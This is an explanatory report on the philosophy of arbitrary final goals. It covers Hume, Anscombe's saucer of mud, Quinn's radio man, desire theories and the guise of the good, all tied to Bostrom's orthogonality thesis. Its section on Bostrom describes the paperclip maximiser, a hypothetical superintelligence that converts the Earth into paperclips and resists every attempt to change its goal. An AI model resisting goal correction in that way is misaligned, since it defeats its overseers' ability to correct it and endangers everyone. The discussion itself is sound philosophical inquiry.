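# Arbitrary final goals as reasons for action, and the orthogonality thesis

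## What are reasons, final goals and the orthogonality thesis?

An arbitrary final goal is something that an agent pursues for its own sake although nothing appears to recommend it. An example would be counting the grains of sand on a beach with no use for the total and no pleasure in the work. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something intentionally, have argued about whether such goals are possible since Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), where the test case is a man who wants a saucer of mud. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked the related question of whether a very capable machine would have to care about anything that people care about. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that it would not. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two groups arises because they do not always mean the same thing by "reason", "goal" and "rational".

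### Normative and motivating reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is a consideration, good or bad, that an agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister considering a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce obesity among children is a normative reason to introduce it, and if she introduces it for that reason, it is her motivating reason too. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That would be her motivating reason, but it would not help justify the tax.

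A normative reason does not always settle what to do. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone in the room is a reason to keep quiet, and may be the stronger reason. So there can be a reason for an action that nobody ought to perform. Motivating reasons can be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Some philosophers refuse to call a falsehood a reason, but as this report uses the term, Othello's motivating reason is Desdemona's supposed infidelity, while the fact that he believed in it explains the killing.

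A person's motivating reasons are the considerations she responds to, which are distinct from her goals. If someone digs over a flower bed to grow vegetables, growing vegetables is her goal, and a motivating reason might be that the soil is too hard for seedlings. Likewise, a person's reasons for wanting something are the considerations, "if any", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, in response to which she wants it. Much of the philosophical dispute about arbitrary goals is over whether someone can want a thing, and act on that desire, without any such consideration.

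### Final goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to a final goal. Filing a tax return, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is an instrumental goal for almost everyone. People do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. Those things may be wanted for the sake of something else, but the chain eventually ends in something wanted for its own sake, perhaps an evening with friends. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people place some value on their own survival as such. Bostrom points out that a machine might place none on its own survival and still have an instrumental reason to stay in existence, since it could then do more to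 achieve its final goals. A final goal can change, and it need not come last.

Economists and decision theorists often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. In symbols, *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when the agent likes B at least as much as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means the agent can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then the agent likes C at least as much as A.

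When an agent is unsure what will happen, the order in which she ranks the outcomes is no longer enough to determine what she should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best outcome is being dry with free hands, followed by being dry but carrying the umbrella, and then getting wet. Suppose their utilities are 10, 5 and 0. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose a second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but with utilities of 8, 4 and 2. For her, taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4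 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

The two walkers differ in how good the middle outcome is compared with the extremes. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that gambles can measure this. If a walker can choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, we can adjust the odds until she is indifferent. The first walker is indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is one half, because 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. The second is indifferent when it is one third, because 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second.

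Utility in this sense measures preference. Earlier writers such as Jeremy Bentham used the word for pleasure or happiness, and a few modern ones use it for objective goodness. Most decision theorists ask only whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, not which desires are appropriate. A utility function that scores each outcome by how many grains of sand somebody has counted is as well formed as either walker's.

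### Hume on reason and ends

The idea that reasoning helps people pursue their ends but does not determine those ends is much older than decision theory. Its classic statement comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant emotions and desires generally. He divided reasoning into two kinds and argued that neither can start an action by itself. The first kind traces abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what will pay a debt, and without some such purpose the total would not move him to act. The second kind discovers causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who is indifferent to both. Hume also argued that reason cannot hold back a passion, because only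 a contrary impulse can do that and reason cannot produce one.

Hume also argued that passions cannot conflict with reason, because they do not represent anything. On his account, something conflicts with reason only if it misrepresents the world, as a false opinion does. Being angry no more represents the world than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall does.

Hume did allow that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, he put the fault in the judgment. He wrote that if someone convinced him that a fruit he longed for tasted bad, his longing would stop. Without such a mistake, Hume held, no desire is contrary to reason, not even a preference for "the destruction of the whole world" over a scratch on his finger. He was not defending selfishness, since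 he found it equally consistent with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought reason places any requirements on action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some read him as holding that reason at least requires people to take the known means to their ends, and others as holding that it requires nothing. On both readings, reason cannot assess the ends themselves.

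Hume thus makes two claims, one about what moves people and one about what reason can criticise. Later philosophers developed the first into the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes that it is about to rain will not reach for an umbrella unless she also wants to stay dry. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu (2009) argues for a strict version with two parts. First, an action requires a desire, and no other state of mind except a belief about means. Second, reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from one she already has. Someone who wants to be in Edinburgh by noon can read the timetable and come to want to catch the nine o'clock train, but the timetable could not give her that desire without an existing one.

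Many philosophers reject this. Stephen Darwall, for instance, describes a case in which, he claims, a person reasons her way to a new motivation without any earlier desire. Sinhababu thinks he can explain such cases, but he defends the theory only for human beings and does not think it is true of every possible agent, so it cannot simply be applied to machines. The theory also leaves Hume's other claim open, because one can hold that every action needs a desire and still think some desires are irrational.

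### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard formulation: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position along one does not fix its position along the other. Bostrom meant that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations could exist, and Bostrom did not claim that they would all be equally easy to build. He also brought up Hume's theory of motivation, which he thought would support the thesis, though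 he thought the thesis could survive without it.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A driver who foresees where traffic will build up and picks the quickest road shows this kind of intelligence, whether or not the trip is worth making. Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something richer that includes wanting what there is reason to want. His example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side,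 because the thesis requires only that such a man could still be a superb planner, for example by booking all his operations for Tuesdays.

He preferred the narrower notion because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very effective without meeting some higher standard of reason. This also makes the thesis more modest than it may sound. The claim that intelligence can accompany any goal would be much bolder if "intelligence" included good judgment about what is worth pursuing.

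Bostrom was most concerned with superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he noted that Deep Blue, which played chess at the highest level, did not qualify because it was good at only one thing. He included "general wisdom" in his list of abilities there, which many people would take to cover knowing what is worth wanting. His 2012 account of intelligence includes nothing of that sort.

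The 2003 paper also contains an early version of the paperclip maximiser, the thesis's best-known illustration. This is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom imagined it turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and resisting every attempt to change its goal.

### Three questions about a strange goal

Someone who says that the paperclip maximiser's goal makes no sense could mean several things. They could mean that no agent could have the goal, or that an agent might have it but nobody else could understand it as the agent's reason, because nobody could see what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view. Or they could mean that having the goal would be irrational. These claims are about possibility, intelligibility and rationality respectively, and a person may accept one while rejecting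 another.

The philosopher Warren Quinn made famous the case of a man who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to. He doesn't want music or news, and he sees nothing good about having the radio on. One might well think such a man is possible. But his action doesn't seem intelligible, in the sense that others could understand the radio's being on as his reason for turning the knob, because he himself sees nothing good in it. He is still not irrational by Hume's test, since he has no false belief about the radio and his means of turning it on work.

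That combination is tenable only if a goal's possibility does not depend on its intelligibility, and many philosophers think that it does. If whatever moves an agent to act must look to the agent at least somewhat like a good reason, then the man's disposition gives him no motive. He would be turning on the radio much as other people blink, without having it on as a goal. More generally, if no agent could see anything good in a thing, nobody could pursue it for its own sake, so whether a goal is intelligible would settle whether it is possible.

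How many goals this would exclude depends on how close the resemblance has to be. Jonathan Dancy requires only that a motivating reason be the kind of thing that could count in favour of an action, since it must be possible to act for a good reason. He used this requirement to argue against the view that motivating reasons are states of mind, and it excludes no particular goal. Donald Davidson set the stronger requirement that, from the agent's own point of view at the time, there was "something to be said for the action". Such a requirement could exclude some goals, if there are limits to what an agent can find something to be said for. A machine might still fill the world with paperclips, but it would be doubtful whether it did so for a reason, in the sense in which the minister had a reason for her tax.

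## Can someone want something pointless for its own sake?

A desire is pointless if someone wants a thing as an end but sees nothing good, pleasant, interesting or useful in it. Quinn's man with the radio seems to have such a desire. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined another man, who asks for a saucer of mud and says he doesn't want it for anything. Philosophers often cite the two cases together, but Anscombe asked when we can understand someone as wanting a thing at all, while Quinn asked whether being set on getting a thing gives anyone a reason to get it.

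### Anscombe's saucer of mud

Anscombe had in mind the kind of wanting that shows in what people do. She set aside wishes that a person can't try to fulfil, such as the wish to have been born a century earlier. When someone does try to get something, we can ask what he wants it for. A farmer on his way to market might say he wants to buy a Jersey cow and, when asked what for, that any farm like his could do with one. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, uses this exchange to show how absurd it would be to then ask the farmer what he wants with a thing he could do with. We may still wonder why his farm needs a Jersey, but we have found out what he sees in buying one.

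The farmer's last answer is what Anscombe called a desirability characterisation, a description of what is desirable about the wanted thing. She argued that the question "What for?" stays open until someone gives such a description, which settles it.

The man with the mud says that he just wants it. Anscombe thought that anyone who took him seriously would keep looking for what appealed to him about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he enjoys the feel of it, or he would like to have something to call his own. Any of these would be an adequate answer. But suppose he rejects them all and says he needn't describe the mud as desirable, because philosophers have taught that anything can be an object of desire. Anscombe considered this reply "fair nonsense".

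Anscombe's reasons are clearest in a companion example. A man says he wants a pin. Someone gives him one, and he says thank you, puts it down and forgets about it. Anscombe asked what showed that he had wanted a pin, rather than to see whether anyone would bother to give him one. She would accept that he had wanted it if he carried it everywhere from then on, but then we could also say, for example, that he feels uncomfortable without it. So the behaviour that would convince us that he wanted the pin would also suggest what he saw in it.

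That last step is open to doubt. A man might guard a pin for years, and we might never find a better explanation than that he wants to keep it. That explanation describes his desire, but not anything attractive about keeping a pin. Anscombe accepted wanting to own a thing as the beginning of an explanation, even if the owner was an idiot. If that is enough, very few desires will fail her test.

A desirability characterisation describes what is good about a goal, though it is easy to mistake for a further goal. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, explains the difference with someone queuing at an amusement park. He is queuing to get a ticket, he is getting a ticket to ride the roller coaster, and he wants to ride the roller coaster because it is fun. Fun is what makes the ride desirable, not something else he will do after it. Asking why he wants to have fun would only show that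 we hadn't understood him, but we could sensibly ask what is fun about the ride and be told that it is thrilling.

Anscombe didn't think that everyone wants the same thing under different names. Something can be pleasant without being healthy, or suit a person's position without being either, and wanting it doesn't require seeing any particular one of these qualities in it. People also don't always pursue what they see as good in some way. Gosling gives the example of a diner who thinks lobster is tasty but indigestible and decides to eat it anyway.

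She did set a limit. A person may be wrong that a thing is good in a particular way, but that way of being good must really be "one of the many forms of good". E. J. Bond infers from this, in *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), that a person who wants something worthless must be mistaken about the thing, not about what counts as desirable. Someone who drinks a useless tonic for his health is wrong about the tonic but right that health is worth having. If he drank it because he thought being brown was a merit in itself, we still wouldn't understand what he wanted it for.

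Wicked aims can pass this test. Milton's Satan says "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe thought we could ask him what was good about evil, and he could answer that in choosing it, his will stays free and submits to nobody. Liberty is a recognisable good, whatever he does with it. She also considered a Nazi who thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. His answer ends the question "What for?", but she thought his reasoning could still be criticised.

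When people doodle, or stretch up to see whether they can reach a mark on the wall, "no particular reason" is a good answer if we ask why. But Anscombe denied that this answer always makes sense. If a man collected every green book he owned, laid them out neatly on his roof, and said he had no particular reason, we wouldn't understand him.

Gosling doubted that running out of answers to "What do you want that for?" is a reliable sign of having reached something good. He imagined looking for a restaurant on holiday because he wants breakfast. If someone asks what he wants breakfast for, he is at a loss. He can say that it is enjoyable or keeps him going through the morning, but these reasons hadn't occurred to him before, so they can't have been what he wanted it for. He just always has breakfast. The question sounds silly because breakfast is so familiar, and he thought the same might be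 true of questions about health and pleasure.

In that case the man with the mud may simply be unusual, though Anscombe explicitly denied that the question depends on which wants are usual. Breakfast may also be a weak counterexample, because anyone else can say what it is for when the man on holiday can't, while nobody can say what the mud is for.

### Is there anything unclear about wanting mud?

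Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that much of the trouble in understanding a man who wants a saucer of mud is grammatical. "I want a fish" means one thing in a restaurant and another when fishing on a river bank, and we can tell which because we know what people usually want with fish. We have no such knowledge about saucers of mud. But the man can remove the doubt by saying in full what he wants. If he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, we know exactly what would satisfy him. Lenman adds that this is why we may think him weird.

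We can understand what someone wants without understanding why anyone would want it. Lenman mentions a passenger who wants the most uncomfortable seat on the plane. The request is baffling, but it is clear what the passenger is asking for. Lenman accepts that the desire for mud is baffling in the same way. He objects that Anscombe moved from this to the much stronger claim that the man's words mean nothing. Her talk of "babbling" and of depriving a word of sense gives his objection some support.

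She had been more careful earlier in the book, when discussing the green books. She explained there that to say the man's answer makes no sense is to say that we can't understand him, not that the language has no place for his words. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, takes understanding the person to be the important kind of intelligibility and thinks that spelling out the desire does nothing to restore it. We can state precisely what a compulsive hand-washer has an urge to do, such as wash her hands seven more times, and be no closer to understanding the urge as a desire.

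Lenman is right that the desire has a clear content, but people can describe a thing exactly without wanting it, as the man with the pin may have done. To tell whether the man wants the mud, we would have to see how he behaves. If he turned down a saucer of sand, went to some trouble over the mud, and minded when it dried out, it would be hard to deny that he wanted it. If he also had no further use for it, it would be hard to deny that he wanted it for its own sake. Anscombe could still object that we don't see how the mud looks from his point of view. That makes his desire unintelligible, but not impossible, unless wanting a thing requires a point of view that others could make sense of. David Lewis later raised this issue with the same saucer of mud.

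### Quinn's radio man

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn imagines being in a "strange functional state" such that, whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. The state consists of nothing more than this disposition. Quinn accepts that it may help explain causally why he turns on a particular radio, but he denies that it gives him even a weak reason to do so.

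Quinn was arguing against the view that the rationality of a choice ultimately depends on desires and similar attitudes, which can't be true or false. Many people who hold this view also think that a desire is just a state that, together with a person's beliefs, moves them to bring something about. If both ideas are correct, and every desire provides some reason, then the radio man has a desire to turn on radios and therefore a reason to do it. Quinn thought he plainly has no such reason. He concluded that his opponents had left something out of their account of desire, namely some evaluation of the thing desired, but not that desires never make a choice rational.

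One can reject this argument by denying that every desire provides a reason. Desires may be necessary for reasons without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire. Anyone who takes this view needs to explain what distinguishes the desires that do provide reasons.

Quinn relied on his readers to agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss argue for this verdict in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. Their radio man acts intentionally. He will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. They imagine him asking himself why he does this. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy turning the radios on, and it does nobody any good. He may have noticed from watching himself that he keeps doing it, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it again. The only reasonable conclusion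 for him is that he has no reason.

Smithies and Weiss then add the principle that a person has a normative reason only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has it. They mean the kind of reason that bears on what it is rational for him to do given what he has to go on. It follows that the radio man has no such reason. Some philosophers will reject the principle, but the man's own reflections are fairly persuasive without it. Quinn's objection depends on the man being possible, and nothing in the argument suggests that he couldn't exist.

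David Copp and David Sobel reply that a mere disposition to turn on radios lacks something a desire needs. Someone who thinks that reasons come from desires can therefore agree with Quinn about the man without giving up that view. If Copp and Sobel are right, though, it should be possible to add what is missing and see whether the man's behavior then makes any more sense.

Suppose silent radios catch a man's eye from across a room, and he keeps thinking about them when he is trying to do something else. This makes him more like a person who wants something, but a tune can also keep coming back to someone who would be glad to be rid of it. T. M. Scanlon thought insistent attention was typical of desire, but he meant attention to considerations that seem to count in favour of the thing desired, and this man sees no such considerations.

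The radio man's urge makes a little more sense if he is miserable when he can't get at a radio and relieved when he can, because he then at least has something to gain. But Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, recalls that the young Augustine prayed for chastity, "but not yet", because he wanted his lust satisfied and was afraid that God would cure it. We can ask whether the radio man would also rather satisfy his urge than lose it. If he would happily take a pill that removed the urge, he wants relief, and turning on radios is only a means to it. If he would refuse the pill because the radios would stay off, he wants them on for its own sake, but his relief doesn't explain what he sees in having them on.

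Pleasure makes the most difference. If he enjoys turning on radios, we understand him at once, much as we understand people who like popping bubble wrap. This ordinary feature of desire makes sense of his behaviour even if he makes no judgement of value, such as that it is good for radios to be on. But his desire is then no longer pointless, because he finds something pleasant in what he does, and Anscombe would accept "it's pleasant" as an answer to her question.

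Yao doubts that feelings are always enough to make a desire understandable. If a woman has a compulsion to line her roof with green books, it helps very little to learn that the prospect excites her and that she would be distressed if she had to stop. Bubble wrap may be different because most of us can imagine enjoying popping it, but have no idea what there is to enjoy about the books. It doesn't help if a person approves of his own urge, either. In an example of Michael Smith's, a man has always had a yen to drink a can of paint. Yao says the man would be even more baffling if he also identified with the yen and hoped that it would prevail.

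Lenman would add other desires. He imagines someone who expects the music to give him pleasure, doesn't want to look back with regret on a life without any, and knows that other people don't much like those who never have fun. Turning on the radio makes more sense as these desires connect, even though we have added only ordinary desires and beliefs. Lenman concludes that reasons emerge from stable patterns of desire, even if a single disconnected desire can't supply one. This is a good answer to Quinn, but it doesn't help the man who wants a radio on for its own sake, since the person Lenman describes wants it on for the music.

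### What is a desire?

Whether the radio man wants anything depends partly on what a desire is. The main accounts of desire imply different answers about him and about the man with the mud.

| Account | To desire something is | The man with the mud | The radio man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | to be in a state that, with one's beliefs, moves one to bring it about | Wants mud if he is disposed to get it | Wants the radios on |
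| Pleasure-based | to be disposed to feel drawn to it, or to enjoy the thought of it | Wants mud if the prospect attracts him | Has an urge but no desire |
| Evaluative | to see it as desirable in some respect | Doesn't want mud unless he sees something desirable in it | Has an urge but no desire |

The dispositional account makes pointless desires easy to have, and its critics think it makes them too easy. Platts discusses Richard Taylor's version of the Sisyphus myth, in which the gods pity Sisyphus and implant a substance in him that gives him an urge to roll stones. Taylor thought Sisyphus would be getting exactly what he wanted. Platts thinks he would merely have a drive, and compares him with a Sisyphus who rolls stones to appease the gods. The second Sisyphus would presumably stop if he decided the gods were dead, and try other ways of appeasing them if he could think of any.

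But these differences arise because Platts has given his Sisyphus a further purpose. Someone who wanted the stone at the top of the hill for its own sake could also plan, perhaps by resting to save his strength or looking for a lever. The radio man who stays away from explosives is flexible in the same way. Such flexibility is a good sign that a person is doing more than twitching, but much weaker evidence that he sees anything good in what he is doing.

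Smithies and Weiss defend a feeling-based account, which supports the man who wants mud more than the other accounts do. They hold that feeling positively about a prospect gives a person at least some reason to bring it about. If the thought of mud attracts the man, he has a desire for it and some reason to get it, even if he can't name anything good about it. One drawback of this view is that a creature without feelings would have no desires, even if it acted just as people do. Smithies and Weiss also leave open whether feeling attracted to a thing represents it as good or is simply a positive way of relating to it. If the former, the man does see something good in mud, and his desire isn't pointless.

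The evaluative account can allow that people sometimes can't say what they see in the things they want. Platts describes an outsider who joins in another community's rituals, such as polishing the car on a Sunday morning, and finds himself moved to take part before he can explain the appeal. He sees the ritual as somehow desirable, and Platts counts that as a real desire. The man with the mud might claim to be in the same position, but Platts would want evidence. Other people can pick up the taste for a ritual, and the outsider's new way of seeing things is likely to affect his other actions. We have no reason to expect either in the case of Taylor's Sisyphus.

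Some accounts don't fit this scheme. *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* proposes that to want something is simply to lack something one needs, where a thing's needs depend on what it is to be a good thing of its kind. On this account, wanting doesn't include a disposition to act, so the radio man's habit doesn't show that he wants the radios on. The man who says he wants mud does want it only if he lacks it and needs it.

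### The undesirable and the adesirable

Yao agrees with much of Anscombe's case but thinks that goodness is the wrong place to set the limit. She starts by observing that we react differently to people depending on whether we can understand their desires. We may resent or condemn someone's desire to do something cruel, and admire a desire to do something kind. When we can't make out what he could be after, these reactions tend to fade, and we are more inclined to study him, treat him or keep our distance. P. F. Strawson called this taking an objective stance towards someone. Whether we respond this way doesn't depend on the person's self-control. We are puzzled by a man who puts green books on his roof with great care, even if he could stop whenever he liked, but we can understand an artist who can't stop to eat or sleep until she gets her work out.

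This creates a difficulty for some defenders of the guise of the good, the thesis that whatever people want seems good to them in some respect. They treat it as a claim about the form of desire, with no restriction on what a person might find good. Yao points out that learning that the man considers having mud good in itself wouldn't help us understand his desire. The same would be true if he wanted to lean a twig of mountain ash against his house and regarded having it there as a final good. For us to understand him, he has to see something in what he wants that a human being could plausibly be attracted to.

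That quality needn't be good, or even seem good to the person it attracts. If someone wants a thing because it is so shiny or so huge, we understand her immediately, without supposing that she thinks shininess or hugeness is good. A defender of the guise of the good might say that such attractions are too crude to count, like a craving for salt. Yao therefore adds the example of charm in conversation. People learn to tell real charm from flattery, so being attracted to charm takes some discernment, which can improve with experience. They may still decide that charm sometimes has nothing good about it.

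Yao distinguishes the undesirable from the "adesirable". Undesirable things are bad, but people often want them. Adesirable things don't attract human beings in any way, so no human being can desire them, whether or not they seem good. Her examples include drinking cans of paint, rubbing one's face along the north-east sides of buildings, and endlessly counting blades of grass, like the man in John Rawls's example. She borrows the idea from Aristotle, who distinguished a "beastly" condition from ordinary vice. It covered some horrifying acts, but also pulling out one's hair and eating earth. He thought it less grave than vice but more frightening.

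None of this rules out such behavior, since Yao allows that mental states other than desires, in her sense, can move people to act. She and a defender of the dispositional account could agree about everything the radio man does and still disagree about whether what moves him is a desire. The classification matters to her because she thinks praise, blame and resentment make sense only where there is a desire that others can understand.

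Yao doesn't offer a theory of what makes a quality naturally attractive, and without one it is hard to tell whether something is adesirable or merely unfamiliar. People in many parts of the world eat earth, and some say they like the taste. She could reply that, once we know about the taste, we can see that eating earth was never adesirable. The same would be true of the saucer of mud if the man said he wanted it because it was cool and slippery. She rules out a human desire for mud in which the person sees no such attractive quality. Her limit comes from what attracts human beings, so it need not hold for a creature with a different nature.

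## Must the reasons people act on resemble good reasons?

Yao's limit on desire comes from what happens to attract human beings. Many philosophers believe in a more general limit, the guise of the good. They think that whatever people want or intentionally do must seem good to them. The idea goes back at least to Plato, and Kant called it an "old formula of the schools". Anscombe and Davidson both held versions of it. If it is true, every motivating reason resembles a good reason, at least from the point of view of the person acting on it, but it is less clear that this rules out any goals.

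### The guise of the good

The thesis has stronger and weaker versions. Socrates gives a strong one in Plato's dialogues when he says that nobody does wrong willingly. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, points out that this rules out real weakness of will, and that most later defenders claim only that people see some good in what they do. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, gives the example of a student who watches a whole season of her favourite series when she should be studying for an exam. She may agree that studying would be better, but the weaker thesis requires only that she see something good about watching, such as how entertaining it is.

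Tenenbaum's main argument for the thesis is an analogy with belief. Believing that it is raining involves taking that to be true, which is why it would be odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Truth is also the standard for beliefs, since a false belief is a mistake. Tenenbaum thinks goodness plays the same two roles in action. When we pursue something, we take it to be good, and if it isn't, our action falls short of its standard.

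Defenders of the guise of the good disagree about what it is to see something as good. On what Tenenbaum calls the content version, a person who acts intentionally believes her action has some good in it. On the attitude version, which he prefers, she needs no such belief, because wanting a thing is itself a way of taking it to be good. A toddler who wants her cup therefore takes it to be good, even if she has no beliefs about goodness.

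Both versions have to account for desires that people disown. Gary Watson imagined a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, although he sees no value in doing so. According to Tenenbaum, hitting the opponent seems good to the player even though he knows it isn't, just as two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

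### Which goals does the thesis rule out?

The analogy with belief also suggests that the guise of the good may not rule out much. People regard whatever they believe as true, but they can still believe that the earth is flat. If goodness plays the same role in wanting, people regard whatever they want as good, but they can still want anything. This is the formal version of the thesis. A man who counts grains of sand for its own sake satisfies it as long as counting them seems good to him. If wanting something is already a way of taking it to be good, he satisfies it just by wanting to count them.

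The substantive version adds that only some things can seem good to anyone. Anscombe seems to have held something like this, since she required that what a person sees in a thing be a real form of good. Oderberg (2015) goes further in *All for the Good*, arguing that even a wrongdoer always aims at something that is in fact good. He defines a living thing's good as the fulfilment of its natural tendencies, which in humans include tendencies towards health, knowledge and friendship. He takes badness to be the absence of such a good, and thinks nobody can aim at a mere absence.

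Oderberg imagines a builder who is told to make a wall vertical and deliberately makes it lean. If the builder is competent and sane, Oderberg thinks, he must have wanted something else, such as the pleasure of disobeying or the chance to finish early. Oderberg says much the same about a tyrant who exterminates a minority so that his own group can dominate. The tyrant wants his group to do well, which is good in itself, and he does evil by pursuing it at the expense of goods that matter more.

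Only the substantive version could exclude an arbitrary goal, and only if its list of goods were fairly short. Oderberg's list is extremely long. He holds that everything that positively exists is good in a basic sense, because it realises some potential, and a complete count of the sand on a beach would presumably qualify. Tenenbaum presents the guise of the good as a restriction on what people can pursue, but it requires only that they conceive of what they do as good. To exclude the man on the beach, we would also have to show that nobody could conceive of counting sand as good, and the guise of the good doesn't imply that.

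### Dancy's constraint

Dancy's requirement connects motivating reasons with normative reasons without mentioning goodness. He held that because people sometimes act for good reasons, a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be a good reason. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, adopts roughly the same principle. He thinks the only motive for denying it would be to protect a conflicting theory.

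It does conflict with the theory Dancy was attacking, that motivating reasons are states of mind. When a driver brakes because a child has run into the road, her belief that the child is there may cause her to brake, but the child's presence is what counts in favour of braking.

We can learn very little from Dancy's constraint about which considerations can move people. It requires a motivating reason to be the sort of thing that could be a good reason for some action, but the reason needn't resemble a good reason for the action it motivates. For example, the fact that a floor has 412 tiles could be a good reason to order 412 replacements. That fact is therefore the right sort of thing to be a motivating reason, and the constraint doesn't prevent someone from whistling because the floor has 412 tiles.

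Asarnow's *Rational Internalism* discusses a converse requirement, which some philosophers also accept. If a fact is a normative reason for someone to do something, it must be possible for that person to do it for that reason. On one common interpretation, if Caligula would never come to care about his victims' pain, however well informed and clear-headed he was, then their pain gives him no reason to stop torturing them. Many philosophers find this conclusion unacceptable. But even if it is right, the requirement limits only which normative reasons Caligula has, not what can move him.

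### Treating something as a reason

Singh argues for a closer connection. He imagines a hiker who meets a mountain lion, knows that mountain lions are dangerous, and decides for that reason to fight it, and a woman who takes allergy medicine because she wrongly thinks she is having a reaction. Both act for a reason, though neither has a good one. Singh thinks they regard the considerations that move them in the same way as people who act for good reasons do. On his account, someone acts for a reason when she represents a consideration as counting in favour of what she does, and this explains, in the right way, why she does it. The second condition is needed because people don't act on every reason they recognise. A man may know that volunteering at a charity would help others, yet do it only to impress someone he is attracted to.

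A person can do this kind of representing without having words for it, holding any belief about what counts in favour of what, or thinking that she ought to do what she is doing. For example, she can see the taste of a second slice of cake as a reason to eat it while thinking that, on balance, she should stop.

Singh's account requires people to regard their reasons as counting in favour of what they do or believe, but it apparently doesn't limit what those reasons can be. A reviewer asked him about someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese for the reason that Trump is president. Singh agrees that we would ordinarily call this unintelligible. But he thinks it is intelligible in a minimal sense, because we know what the person took to support the belief, and that is enough for us to criticise the belief as irrational. The same should apply to someone who whistles because the floor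 has 412 tiles. If he regards the number of tiles as counting in favour of whistling, it is his reason.

On this account, Quinn's radio man doesn't act for a reason, because he sees nothing that counts in favour of turning on radios. If he came to think that a radio being off was a reason to turn it on, he would be acting for a reason, but we would find him just as strange.

One might object that people sometimes act for reasons they think are no good. In Singh's example, Luke goes downstairs yet again to check that he has locked the front door, though he knows that the tiny chance that he forgot doesn't justify another trip. Singh replies that Luke must either still see this chance as a reason on some level, or be acting from compulsion and not really for that reason. Singh denies that Luke could act for that reason without seeing it as a reason at all, because his action would then be unintelligible.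 But that won't persuade anyone who denies that acting for a reason has to be intelligible in this way.

### Velleman and Setiya

In 1979 Michael Stocker complained that nearly all philosophers thought that "the good and only the good attracts". He argued that people can desire the bad as well. David Velleman made a similar criticism in 1992, calling the agent in much philosophy of action "a square", who does something intentionally only if he regards it or its consequences as desirable. Raz quotes this passage in *On The Guise of the Good*.

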